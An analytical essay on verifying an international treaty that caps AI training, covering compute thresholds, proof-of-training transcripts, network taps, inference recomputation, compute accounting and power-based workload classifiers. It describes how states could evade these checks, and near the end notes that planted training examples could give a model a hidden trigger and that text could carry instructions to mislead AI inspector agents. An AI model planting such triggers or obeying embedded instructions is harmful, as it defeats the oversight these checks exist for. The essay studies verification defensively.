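One reader's reply to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suggests that sixtyfold is too high, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into the training data. The same reader thinks threefold is too low, because estimates based on the first stage of training leave out post-training and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Direct comparisons between models do not settle the matter either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the yearly rise in capability for a fixed amount of training at anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale, a sixteenfold spread.

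To see how these rates would affect a treaty, suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP today. The table shows how much computation the training would take after three years, and how long 16 H100s would take to do it at the speed the draft treaty assumes.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 20 years |
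| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 34 days |
| 20-fold | 1.3 × 10^21 | 22 hours |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 | 49 minutes |

The last two rows are only illustrative, since nobody knows whether such rates could last three years. But even at the threefold rate, the model would fit under every ceiling in the four proposals. At the sixfold rate, someone could train it in about a month on a cluster that the strictest proposal leaves unmonitored.

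The parties could keep lowering the limit. Miotti and Wasil propose that they meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The maximum size of an unmonitored cluster would also have to shrink. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers, but they doubt anyone could monitor those and think nobody should.

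### Would a cap slow its own erosion?

Some of the measured progress may depend on growth in computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. It found that the transformer's advantage increases with the size of the training run. Since the computing used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, a single improvement like this could look like a series of new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that efficiency would have improved much less if computing had stayed flat.

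That would help a treaty, because a cap on training would also slow algorithmic progress, and gains measured in the largest runs would be smaller in the small runs that a violator could hide. The draft treaty's warning about the transformer, which Ho and colleagues credit with a 7.2-fold saving by itself, would be less worrying for small clusters. But the experiments covered only some innovations and only the first stage of training. If better data is the main driver, as Epoch AI suspects, there is less reason to expect a cap to slow progress.

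Distillation might also matter less under a treaty than it does now. A small model can learn from a larger one only what the larger one can already do. If nobody can train beyond the ceiling, there will be no new, stronger models to copy, although models from before the agreement will still be available.

### Spreading a run over many sites

Large training runs normally take place in large data centres because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Distributed training relaxes this constraint by letting separate groups of chips work alone for longer and communicate less. Barnett cites 2026 research on this method by frontier AI companies and smaller groups. He considers training on small, scattered clusters one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model without using a monitored site, though he does not claim that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

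If methods for dividing training among clusters become good enough, a large run will no longer need a large cluster. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to reach the draft treaty's ceiling, but 24 of them would take a month if developers could divide the work without any loss. The draft makes this illegal by treating chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are. It also counts chips as a single cluster if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. A violator using slower links would still be breaking the law, but inspectors would struggle to notice.

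The proposed response is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. The draft treaty sets this limit at 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. Chips need much more memory to train a model than to run it, because they must also store the corrections to its weights. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1,000 gigabytes. A cluster at the limit could therefore run one of these models but not train one that size by ordinary methods. A violator would have to train smaller models or split a single model between sites, which usually requires far more communication.

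Barnett says only that a memory limit might be enough. The limit will also protect less as small models improve. If it fails, governments could lower the permitted cluster size further, though this would require more intrusive searches. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a competent violator might disguise it. They could also leave the search to intelligence agencies.

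### Gaining capability without a new run

A finished model can become more useful without any change to its weights. "Reasoning" models, which OpenAI introduced with its o-series, work through a problem at length before answering. Their owner can often get better results by letting them work longer, or by having them make several attempts and choosing the best. This practice, called inference scaling, adds nothing to the model's training FLOP, so a model that was well below the limit when its developer finished it could later do things nobody expected of it.

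Barnett sees a partial defence. If a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of computing power, only large clusters can provide that power, and inspectors should already be watching them. But the inspectors would have to know what the model was working on, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

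Post-training existing models is another way around the draft treaty's limits. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The treaty cannot stop people from using these models, so it only limits how far they can modify them. But at the speed assumed in the draft, 16 H100s would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Someone could therefore exceed that limit on an unmonitored cluster, though training a prohibited new model there would still be impractical.

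### Why Barnett wants restraint to come first

Barnett argues that if governments wait until a model proves dangerous before having its owner delete it, they will be too late. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments therefore need to control only the big clusters before the model exists, but every small cluster that could run a copy afterwards.

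Deletion doesn't solve this, because the owner cannot prove that no copy remains. The weights are an ordinary computer file, and training produces many copies because developers run many instances of the model on different chips and regularly save its state. Even tamper-proof records of the whole process would not be enough, since someone might recover the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, and the developer is best placed to do so. Barnett concludes that "the verifiable deletion of AI model weights is an unsolved problem".

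If a developer created a dangerous model, he would therefore respond by monitoring that developer's inference and continuing to watch for leaks, though he concedes that a copy might already have escaped. He thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running the weights once someone has published them.

The argument about deletion is convincing because no search can prove that every copy of a file is gone, and a state with a strong military reason to keep one could easily hide it. This is why the draft treaty's ceiling is so low. If a mistake is permanent and nobody can predict a model's abilities before training, the limit has to be well below the point where danger seems likely. Such a limit also forbids many harmless models. A trigger based on capability tests would forbid fewer of them, but the tests would come after at least some of the training, when there are already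 weights to copy.

A limit on training may come too late to prevent the first catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a more dangerous one, or if someone could modify it to do so. He assumes that existing models do not meet this definition. Scher and colleagues wrote more tentatively in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the development of superintelligence by much. Developers have since been working hard to automate AI research. If one of their models already meets Barnett's definition, a limit on training would still prevent worse models, but it would not be enough on its own.

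### Restricting the research

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training would not by itself pause AI development, since data and algorithms would continue to improve. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on better AI chips and on more efficient or more distributed training. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

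*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures for checking such restrictions, though Scher does not consider five of them verification in the usual sense. For secret projects, he relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. He suggests modelling whistleblower rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also proposes international search warrants modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to inspect any facility at short notice, which no state has ever used.

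AI companies that continued to run existing models would be easier to check. Inspectors could work at the companies full time, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could search the companies' code for forbidden research and report only suspicious findings, which would protect trade secrets. Both sides would then have to trust that the software had searched all the code and that nobody had evaded its checks.

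The amount of computing power that research needs partly determines how easy it is to detect. Scher cites Barnett's earlier study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with about half of those innovations using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which is half the size of the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the people running a secret project would eventually want to run larger tests.

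One of the measures that Scher values most is to have inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. A secret group might still discover a new method, but it could not use it in the largest data centres without revealing it. The measure can't stop a group that has enough hidden chips to train elsewhere.

Improvements in data would be harder to catch. If they account for most recent progress, a ban that covers only algorithms would miss the main cause. Scher suggests limits on AI-generated training data, or on the subjects it covers, but says improvements in data would be difficult to define. Methods for proving which data a developer used also need more work.

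Automating AI research could undermine the scheme more seriously. Interviews are practical only while few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and think that only hundreds of them may be critical. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need computing power but very few people, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have to search for small clusters again, which known methods already cannot find.

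Scher warns that governments could misuse many of these measures for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. He still expects criminal penalties and the loss of investment to deter most people, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls this figure speculative, and progress might not fall in proportion to effort. Even a partial slowdown would make a limit last longer. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under a ceiling of 10^24 in about four years. If restrictions reduced the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, that would take more than eleven years.

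## How can a declared training run be checked?

Inspectors could expose a developer that under-reports a training run by repeating the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original, and the developer would have to hand over its data, its code and the finished model. It would be much cheaper to repeat a few pieces of the run, in a place from which nothing secret can leak, as Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

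### Fingerprints and transcripts

A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses work at random, about once every ten days, and copies the shard to the developer's own storage. The timing must be random, because a developer that knew when the next copy was due could load harmless weights just before it.

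The firmware also computes a hash of the shard, a short string calculated from its contents. Any change to the shard changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. The chip stores the hash where the developer can't alter it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The verifier then has a hash of the weights without having seen them.

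During the training run, the developer keeps a transcript. It contains the settings, the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices), the training data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model's weights saved along the way.

Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of all the chips the developer owns. They visit the chips or have them brought to a neutral site, check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read out the stored hashes of model weights. For each hash, the developer has to produce a training transcript that leads to those weights. It first hands over only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one version.

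The developer then loads the real transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the hashes and picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it starts from the earlier checkpoint and trains on the declared data for the declared number of steps. It accepts the segment if the resulting weights are within a small tolerance of the later checkpoint's weights. The same cluster can add up the run's total FLOP, search the data for forbidden material or test the finished model, and inspectors learn only the results.

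AI chips also do other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish this work from training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer allows inspectors to monitor. Many chips already sold in 2023 also lacked the security features the scheme needs.

### How many chips to inspect

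If a fraction *p* of the chips holds evidence of undeclared work, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so inspectors find at least one chip with evidence with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1% and inspectors check 300 chips, that probability is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If *p* is 0.1%, they need to check about 3,000 chips for the same confidence. The number of inspections needed depends on *p* and hardly at all on the total number of chips, but a run of a given size uses a smaller fraction of a larger stock, so finding it there takes more inspections.

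Shavit's own formula also accounts for two complications. First, a chip used in a run that breaks the limit may not have recorded a snapshot yet. If chips take one every ten days on average and inspectors look at the past 30 days, about 95% of the chips will have recorded at least one. Second, a snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore claims to catch only runs that reach twice the limit, although the verifier can compensate by halving the threshold.

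Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Those chips are 0.31% of the stock, and 95% of them hold a snapshot, so *p* is about 0.3%. To have a 90% chance of finding one, inspectors need to check 771 chips over the year. Shavit gives the yearly number for other cases:

| Size of the run | Checks if the stock is 100,000 H100s | Checks if the stock is 10 million H100s |
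|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

The column for 10 million chips matters because a government could spread one run over many companies, with each contributing only a few chips. The verifier would then have to treat the whole world's stock as a single pool. For runs of about 10^25 FLOP, Shavit estimated that this would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is harder to enforce. His formula gives about 760,000 checks a year for a stock of 10 million H100s, and the world's stock was already about twice that size at the end of 2025.

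### What the repetition costs

Repeating 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run takes 10^24 FLOP, or about a month on 1,000 H100s. The draft treaty sets the same 10^24 FLOP as its limit for an entire run.

The sampling formula for chips also works for segments of a training run, so inspectors may not need to repeat a fixed percentage of the run. If the developer has falsified 1% of the segments, checking 300 finds at least one falsified segment with 95% probability, however many segments the run has. Those 300 checks repeat 3% of a run divided into 10,000 segments, but only 0.3% if it is divided into 100,000. The shorter segments require the developer to store ten times as many checkpoints. Shavit notes that each checkpoint may take up terabytes, in which case 100,000 would need at least 100 petabytes. The developer would have to keep the checkpoints until inspectors had finished, including those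 from small runs, because a single shard does not show how big a run it came from.

Random checks are much weaker against a developer that falsifies only one segment. If the developer secretly trained the model further and presented the result as the next checkpoint, checking 300 of 10,000 segments at random would have a 3% chance of including the false one. But the weights would probably have moved unusually far between those two checkpoints, so inspectors should first compare how far the weights moved in each segment, then repeat the segments with unusually large changes as well as a random sample.

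### Forged transcripts

Shavit's method of repeating segments of training comes from "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. Other researchers soon found ways to forge the evidence. Forgery is an even harder problem for a treaty, because a developer hiding a violation can start from the true transcript, while a thief has only the finished model. The developer may also be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run.

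A treaty would need what Shavit calls a "proof of training transcript". Checking a transcript must take at most a time *J*, and forging one that passes with high probability must take at least a time *F*. A transcript counts as forged if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than an agreed amount. The aim is a small *J* and a very large *F*. In 2023 Shavit suggested some partial defences but left open the problem of finding a method with provable values of both.

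- The developer has to generate the starting weights from a short random seed, which inspectors can check. Otherwise it could report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from the weights where the last one ended.
- The developer commits to its data and settings before training, by having the chips record a hash of them. It can't yet know which weights the chips will later capture, so it can't prepare a false story that leads to them.
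- Inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so a forger cannot be sure of passing.

The seed rule does not fit post-training, which starts from a finished model. Inspectors would have to trace that model back to its own declared run. Committing to the data in advance is also difficult for reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training. The model learns from its own attempts at a task, so most of the data do not exist until training is under way.

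### Recording the cables instead of the chips

Shavit's scheme relies on firmware that the developer cannot disable. A government with physical access to its chips might be able to disable it, and Shavit relies on later inspections to reveal the damage. If the government also controls the company that writes the firmware, the two could include a way to switch off the recording.

The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that does not rely on the developer's chips at all. Nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies collude to cheat, the other side uses the inspections to steal secrets, and neither side accepts the other's processors. He also wants operators to be able to add the system to existing data centres within weeks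 or months, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

The design separates recording from checking. Network taps sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. They hash everything that passes, without interpreting it, and the verifier receives only the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes taps of this kind. Who would build them, and why both sides might trust them, is a separate problem. The developer receives the same hashes and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the taps are not sending out anything else. It keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and lists what each stretch of data was.

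At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the hashes and demand the data they were computed from. The check then takes place in a sealed room inside the developer's data centre, on at least three separate small clusters. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and the third belongs to an outside party.

1. The developer supplies the data, together with the details needed to repeat the computation.
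2. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and the developer's list.
3. Each cluster repeats the computation and compares the result with the recorded one.
4. Each cluster tests whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts, and the room releases an answer only if they agree.

Repeating AI computations takes fast chips, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore proposes that a simple, trusted device send the inputs to a fast, untrusted chip without revealing the developer's claimed output, so the chip can give the right answer only by doing the computation.

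The developer fails the check outright if it cannot produce the data or if the data do not match the hash. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the developer may have lied, but there may also have been a technical fault or an error in the recorded details. If the three clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and the disagreement leads to an investigation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end by attributing the failure to error or malice. His paper leaves open what those steps should be.

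The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a large model on their own, and taps can handle the small amount of text going in and out. In a training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample the very fast links inside it, and engineers are still testing whether they can tap those links reliably. Checking training also takes more computation. Cankaya thinks the sealed room could be as small as three server racks, which may be enough to check samples of inference. But a rack of 72 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run, and each of the three clusters would have to do this work. Using faster chips or checking a much smaller share of the run would reduce the time.

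Harack and colleagues judge that rules for data centres could be verifiable after a few years of serious effort. They have a similar scheme in mind, which combines special hardware in each data centre with a separate facility that both sides have verified. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of Cankaya's design, notes at his request that the design is a proposal and that many of its pieces still need extensive work.

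A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for the sealed room by letting a developer show that a computation gave a certain output without revealing the private inputs. Producing a proof for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on a single A100 chip. Cankaya's method uses one such pass to check a finished answer of up to about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Proving every token of an answer that long as the model generates it would take about 18 days. Both figures are for inference with a fairly small model, and he treats these proofs as a fallback in case they come to require less computation.

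### Why the numbers don't match exactly

Repeating a computation on real hardware often gives a slightly different result, even when everyone is honest. Computers round decimal numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

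AI chips keep more digits, but they add up a great many numbers, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how the operator has divided the work. It can also depend on how many other users' requests the chip is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times, with settings that should have removed all randomness.

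One remedy is to write software that always adds in the same order, so that results match exactly on identical chips. Cankaya would let developers keep their usual software but record everything that affects the rounding, including the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided and the number of requests in each batch. A verifier could then imitate the original rounding on different hardware. He has demonstrated this for inference on a model with 4 billion weights, using a program not yet optimised for speed.

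### Setting a tolerance

The other remedy is to accept small differences and work out how large a difference should raise suspicion. Karvonen and colleagues did this for inference. A language model scores every possible next token, then the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier knows the random seed, it can add the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched.

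When the tokens differ, the verifier compares their totals in its own calculation. Suppose the verifier's token has a total of 12.31 and the provider's has 12.30. Rounding could easily explain that gap. If the provider's token has a total of only 7, something other than rounding is probably the cause. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens, counting a matching token as zero, and compares the result with the averages from runs it knows to be honest, which set the tolerance.

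To test this, Karvonen and colleagues ran three open models honestly, on different chips and with different software, and then in ways that broke the specification, such as rounding the weights to 4 bits to make a model cheaper to run. They report AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered setup looks more suspicious than an honest batch. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column below is stricter because it considers only tolerances that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. The results shown are for the hardest of the three models.

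| Change | Tokens compared | AUC | AUC with at most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored context rounded to 8 bits | 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| Stored context rounded to 8 bits | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slightly more randomness in the choice of tokens | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

The first row shows the paper's main result, an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. With a strict limit on false alarms, the same change takes about 1,000 tokens to detect reliably, and the smallest change goes undetected even after 10,000. It was missed because the tolerance was wide enough to cover two generations of Nvidia chips. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change. Combining the gaps differently also improved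 the detection of rare errors. A tolerance that has to cover different hardware leaves more room to cheat, which would matter even more if the two sides used chips from different makers.

A second version of the method compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It needs only about four tokens to detect weights rounded to 4 bits, even under the strict limit. But the provider has to save these records as it works, and they show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

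Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a treaty. If inspectors make 300 independent checks on an honest developer, they should expect three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 95%. Inspectors would have to lower the rate by comparing many more tokens per check, or treat a first mismatch only as a reason to check again. Karvonen and colleagues also tried their method on five companies that offer the same open model. Two of the companies whose answers diverged were using an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference, so they may not have been cheating.

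### From inference to training

Some of this carries over to training, where rounding also causes the differences and inspectors could again set the tolerance by repeating honest runs. Reinforcement learning also includes a lot of inference, because the model produces the attempts it learns from. Inspectors could probably check those attempts much as Karvonen and colleagues check a chatbot's answers, to confirm that the declared model produced them. This would help because a developer can't commit to that data in advance.

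The error rates do not carry over to training, because Karvonen and colleagues tested only inference. They check an answer by feeding the provider's actual tokens back into the model, so a difference at one token does not affect the next. In training, each step starts from the weights that the last one produced, and small differences build up. Shavit warns that even two honest repetitions gradually drift apart. A longer segment therefore needs a wider tolerance, which makes forgery easier. Shorter segments keep the tolerance tight but require storing more checkpoints.

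Most of these tests also covered ordinary shortcuts and mistakes rather than determined cheating. In one test of deliberate evasion, the researchers adjusted a model's randomness to fool a simpler detector, and their own method still worked. But a state trying to evade a treaty could spend months privately searching for many small changes to a training run that each stay within the tolerance and together have a large effect. The published error rates don't show whether that is possible.

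### What a match leaves open

If inspectors repeat a segment of the run and the result matches, they know that the declared code and data turn one checkpoint into the next. If enough segments match, and a fingerprint from a chip or a cable ties the transcript to work that took place, they can be fairly confident about how the model was trained and how many operations the run took. They could then catch a developer that reported a large run as a small one.

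When a recomputed training run matches the declared one, the verifier still learns very little about the data. A developer could honestly declare a set of text files without mentioning that a stronger, forbidden model wrote them. The recomputation would match, even though the new model had learned from the forbidden one. The transcript would not include the computing power used to produce the text. Someone could also plant examples that teach the model to behave differently when it sees a secret signal. The recomputation would again match, because those examples were part of the data.

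Inspectors would therefore also have to examine the data. Shavit suggests running agreed programs on it in the trusted cluster, for example to look for code that exploits security flaws. Cankaya suggests AI "inspector agents" that could read the material inside the sealed room and report only a verdict, but lists their reliability against deliberate deception as an open question. The text they read could contain instructions meant to mislead them, and hidden signals might look like ordinary data. For data generated by another model, inspectors could ask for that model's records and repeat some of its work, but only if the developer admits the model exists.

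Recomputation can check only the work that someone declared or a tap recorded. Even a perfect transcript of one run does not show that the same chips did no other work. To establish that, inspectors need to account for the chips' remaining time and capacity.

### The pilots

Two companies that build verification technology are trying to turn these ideas into working systems. Most of what follows comes from their own accounts, and they have an interest in the technology's success. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after late July 2026, describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s, which is close to the inference half of Cankaya's design. The post gives no results, and because DiFR checks inference, a successful pilot would not by itself show that inspectors can check a training run.

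The other company, Lucid Computing, is a startup that runs a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster, according to Amodo. A government-funded red team, which tries to break the system, controls the test plan and publishes its findings even when they are unfavourable. Lucid also offers researchers free access to a site in Sunnyvale, California. The company's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* describes one installed cabinet there and says AI chips are under consideration but "not guaranteed".

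Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists both the security of the servers that would repeat the computation and the secure installation of taps as "not on track", and reports that attempts to break recomputation have not started. The company aims to have a complete system in a working data centre within 18 months, with a competent team paid to attack it.

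## How can undeclared work on known chips be ruled out?

An operator can show that its chips did no hidden work by showing that they had no time left for it. Researchers call this compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much computing the chips could have done over a period, then subtract the declared work they have verified, for example by recomputation. If almost nothing is left over, the chips cannot have done a large secret training run as well.

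Avellar and Grunewald give a simple formula for the amount of computing, based on earlier work by Heim and colleagues:

*FLOP performed = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips*

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches. Under one proposal, cloud companies would calculate this figure for each customer and check it against the chip-hours on the customer's bill. A government that runs its own data centres sends no bills, so inspectors would have to measure for themselves how long the chips were active. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the power supply to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to reveal any attempt to bypass them.

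### Ten percentage points of doubt

An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, 10,000 such chips would perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days (2.6 million seconds). Suppose the operator declares 40% of this, about 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors confirm all of it. If 40% is the most that anyone could get out of these chips, the declared work filled all 30 days. If a skilled operator could have reached 50%, the declared work needed only 24 days, and the chips could have performed another 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work in the other six.

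That is more than twice the draft treaty's ceiling for a whole training run. To get the unexplained amount below 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would need to know the achievable utilisation to within about four percentage points. The unexplained amount also grows with time. After a year, ten points of uncertainty about the same chips' utilisation would leave 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, which is above even a ceiling of 10^25. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, even 100,000 chips would leave only about a third of the ceiling unexplained after a year.

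The uncertainty about utilisation could well be ten percentage points or more. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. Training runs commonly reach about 50%. Inspectors could narrow the range by checking what other operators have achieved with similar work on similar clusters, but Baker and colleagues expect significant uncertainty to remain.

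To avoid missing undeclared work, inspectors could assume that chips run at high utilisation. An honest operator with inefficient software would then seem to be hiding work. One suggestion is to help such operators reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation. That would amount to giving technology to a rival, although the gains are limited because a chip can't exceed its peak performance.

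Another complication is that chips often do the same calculation twice during training, because recomputing an intermediate result can be quicker than fetching it from memory. Engineers therefore distinguish the operations a model requires from those the hardware performs. An operator that declared only the required operations would leave part of its chips' work unexplained. A treaty could limit the ratio of performed to required operations, but banning repeated calculations altogether would make training substantially less efficient.

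### What a power meter leaves open

Inspectors could also try to infer the amount of work from the electricity used, since every operation takes energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the variation came from the number format, because operations on long, precise numbers take more energy than those on short ones. Even among 16-bit operations, energy use varied twofold. The same meter reading can therefore correspond to very different amounts of work.

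The researchers calculated that if inspectors have only the meter and know the number format of the declared work, the hidden work they can't rule out is at most 1.16 times what the chip could do at peak speed in that format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a format that the chip processes faster.

This is an upper limit, and perhaps no operator could reach it, because the calculation assumes that every unknown simultaneously has the value most favorable to the cheater. In a practical test, the researchers compared honest and dishonest runs that used the same total energy. In the dishonest runs, hidden work used up to 41% of the chip's capacity.

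More information reduces the doubt. The last column below applies the paper's upper limits to the 10,000 chips in the example. These figures are only illustrative, because the measurements come from single A100s and the paper does not extend them to a whole data centre.

| What inspectors know or assume (each row adds to the one above) | Hidden work they can't rule out, as a share of capacity | Over 30 days on the 10,000 chips |
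|---|---|---|
| Power draw and the declared number format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 operations |
| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by repeating it | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as the AI workloads tested | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| The chip's background power draw is that of a chip in use | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

All the rows after the first also require inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, because energy per operation depends on it. An antenna beside the rack might detect it, but Kimpson and colleagues say no method is ready to use. Without the clock speed, repeating the declared work leaves the limit at about 1. Even in the last row, which assumes every condition is met, an undeclared run could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling within a month. A power meter could reveal that a data centre is busy when its operator says it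 is idle, but it can't rule out undeclared work by itself.

### Telling training from inference

If an agreement bans new training but lets companies run existing models, inspectors may only need to know which kind of work the chips are doing, not how many operations they perform. Inference, or running a model, takes one forward pass through the model for each new token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update to the weights. These steps affect a chip's power draw, memory use and temperature.

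In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips already make of themselves, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, totalling about 117 chip-hours, with up to eight chips working together. About 60% of the runs were training, and the rest were inference or other work such as scientific simulation and video processing. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a chip was training. It mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time.

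Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to recognise them. It caught every disguise once it had seen examples. When they withheld one kind of disguise from its training data, it still caught most disguises, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest ones. They had designed those knowing fully how an earlier version of the classifier worked. An inspectorate could try to keep its classifier secret, but a state might steal it or find its weaknesses by experiment.

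A more basic problem is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware will prevent this. They list three requirements: a protected way to read the counters, signed transmission to the verifier, and a guarantee that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Until someone builds hardware that meets them, the 98.2% result is weak evidence that the method would work against a state that owns the machines.

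An external sensor avoids this problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled ten million times a second. The 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the weights. This step depends more on memory speed than on calculation, so the current changes in a recognisable way.

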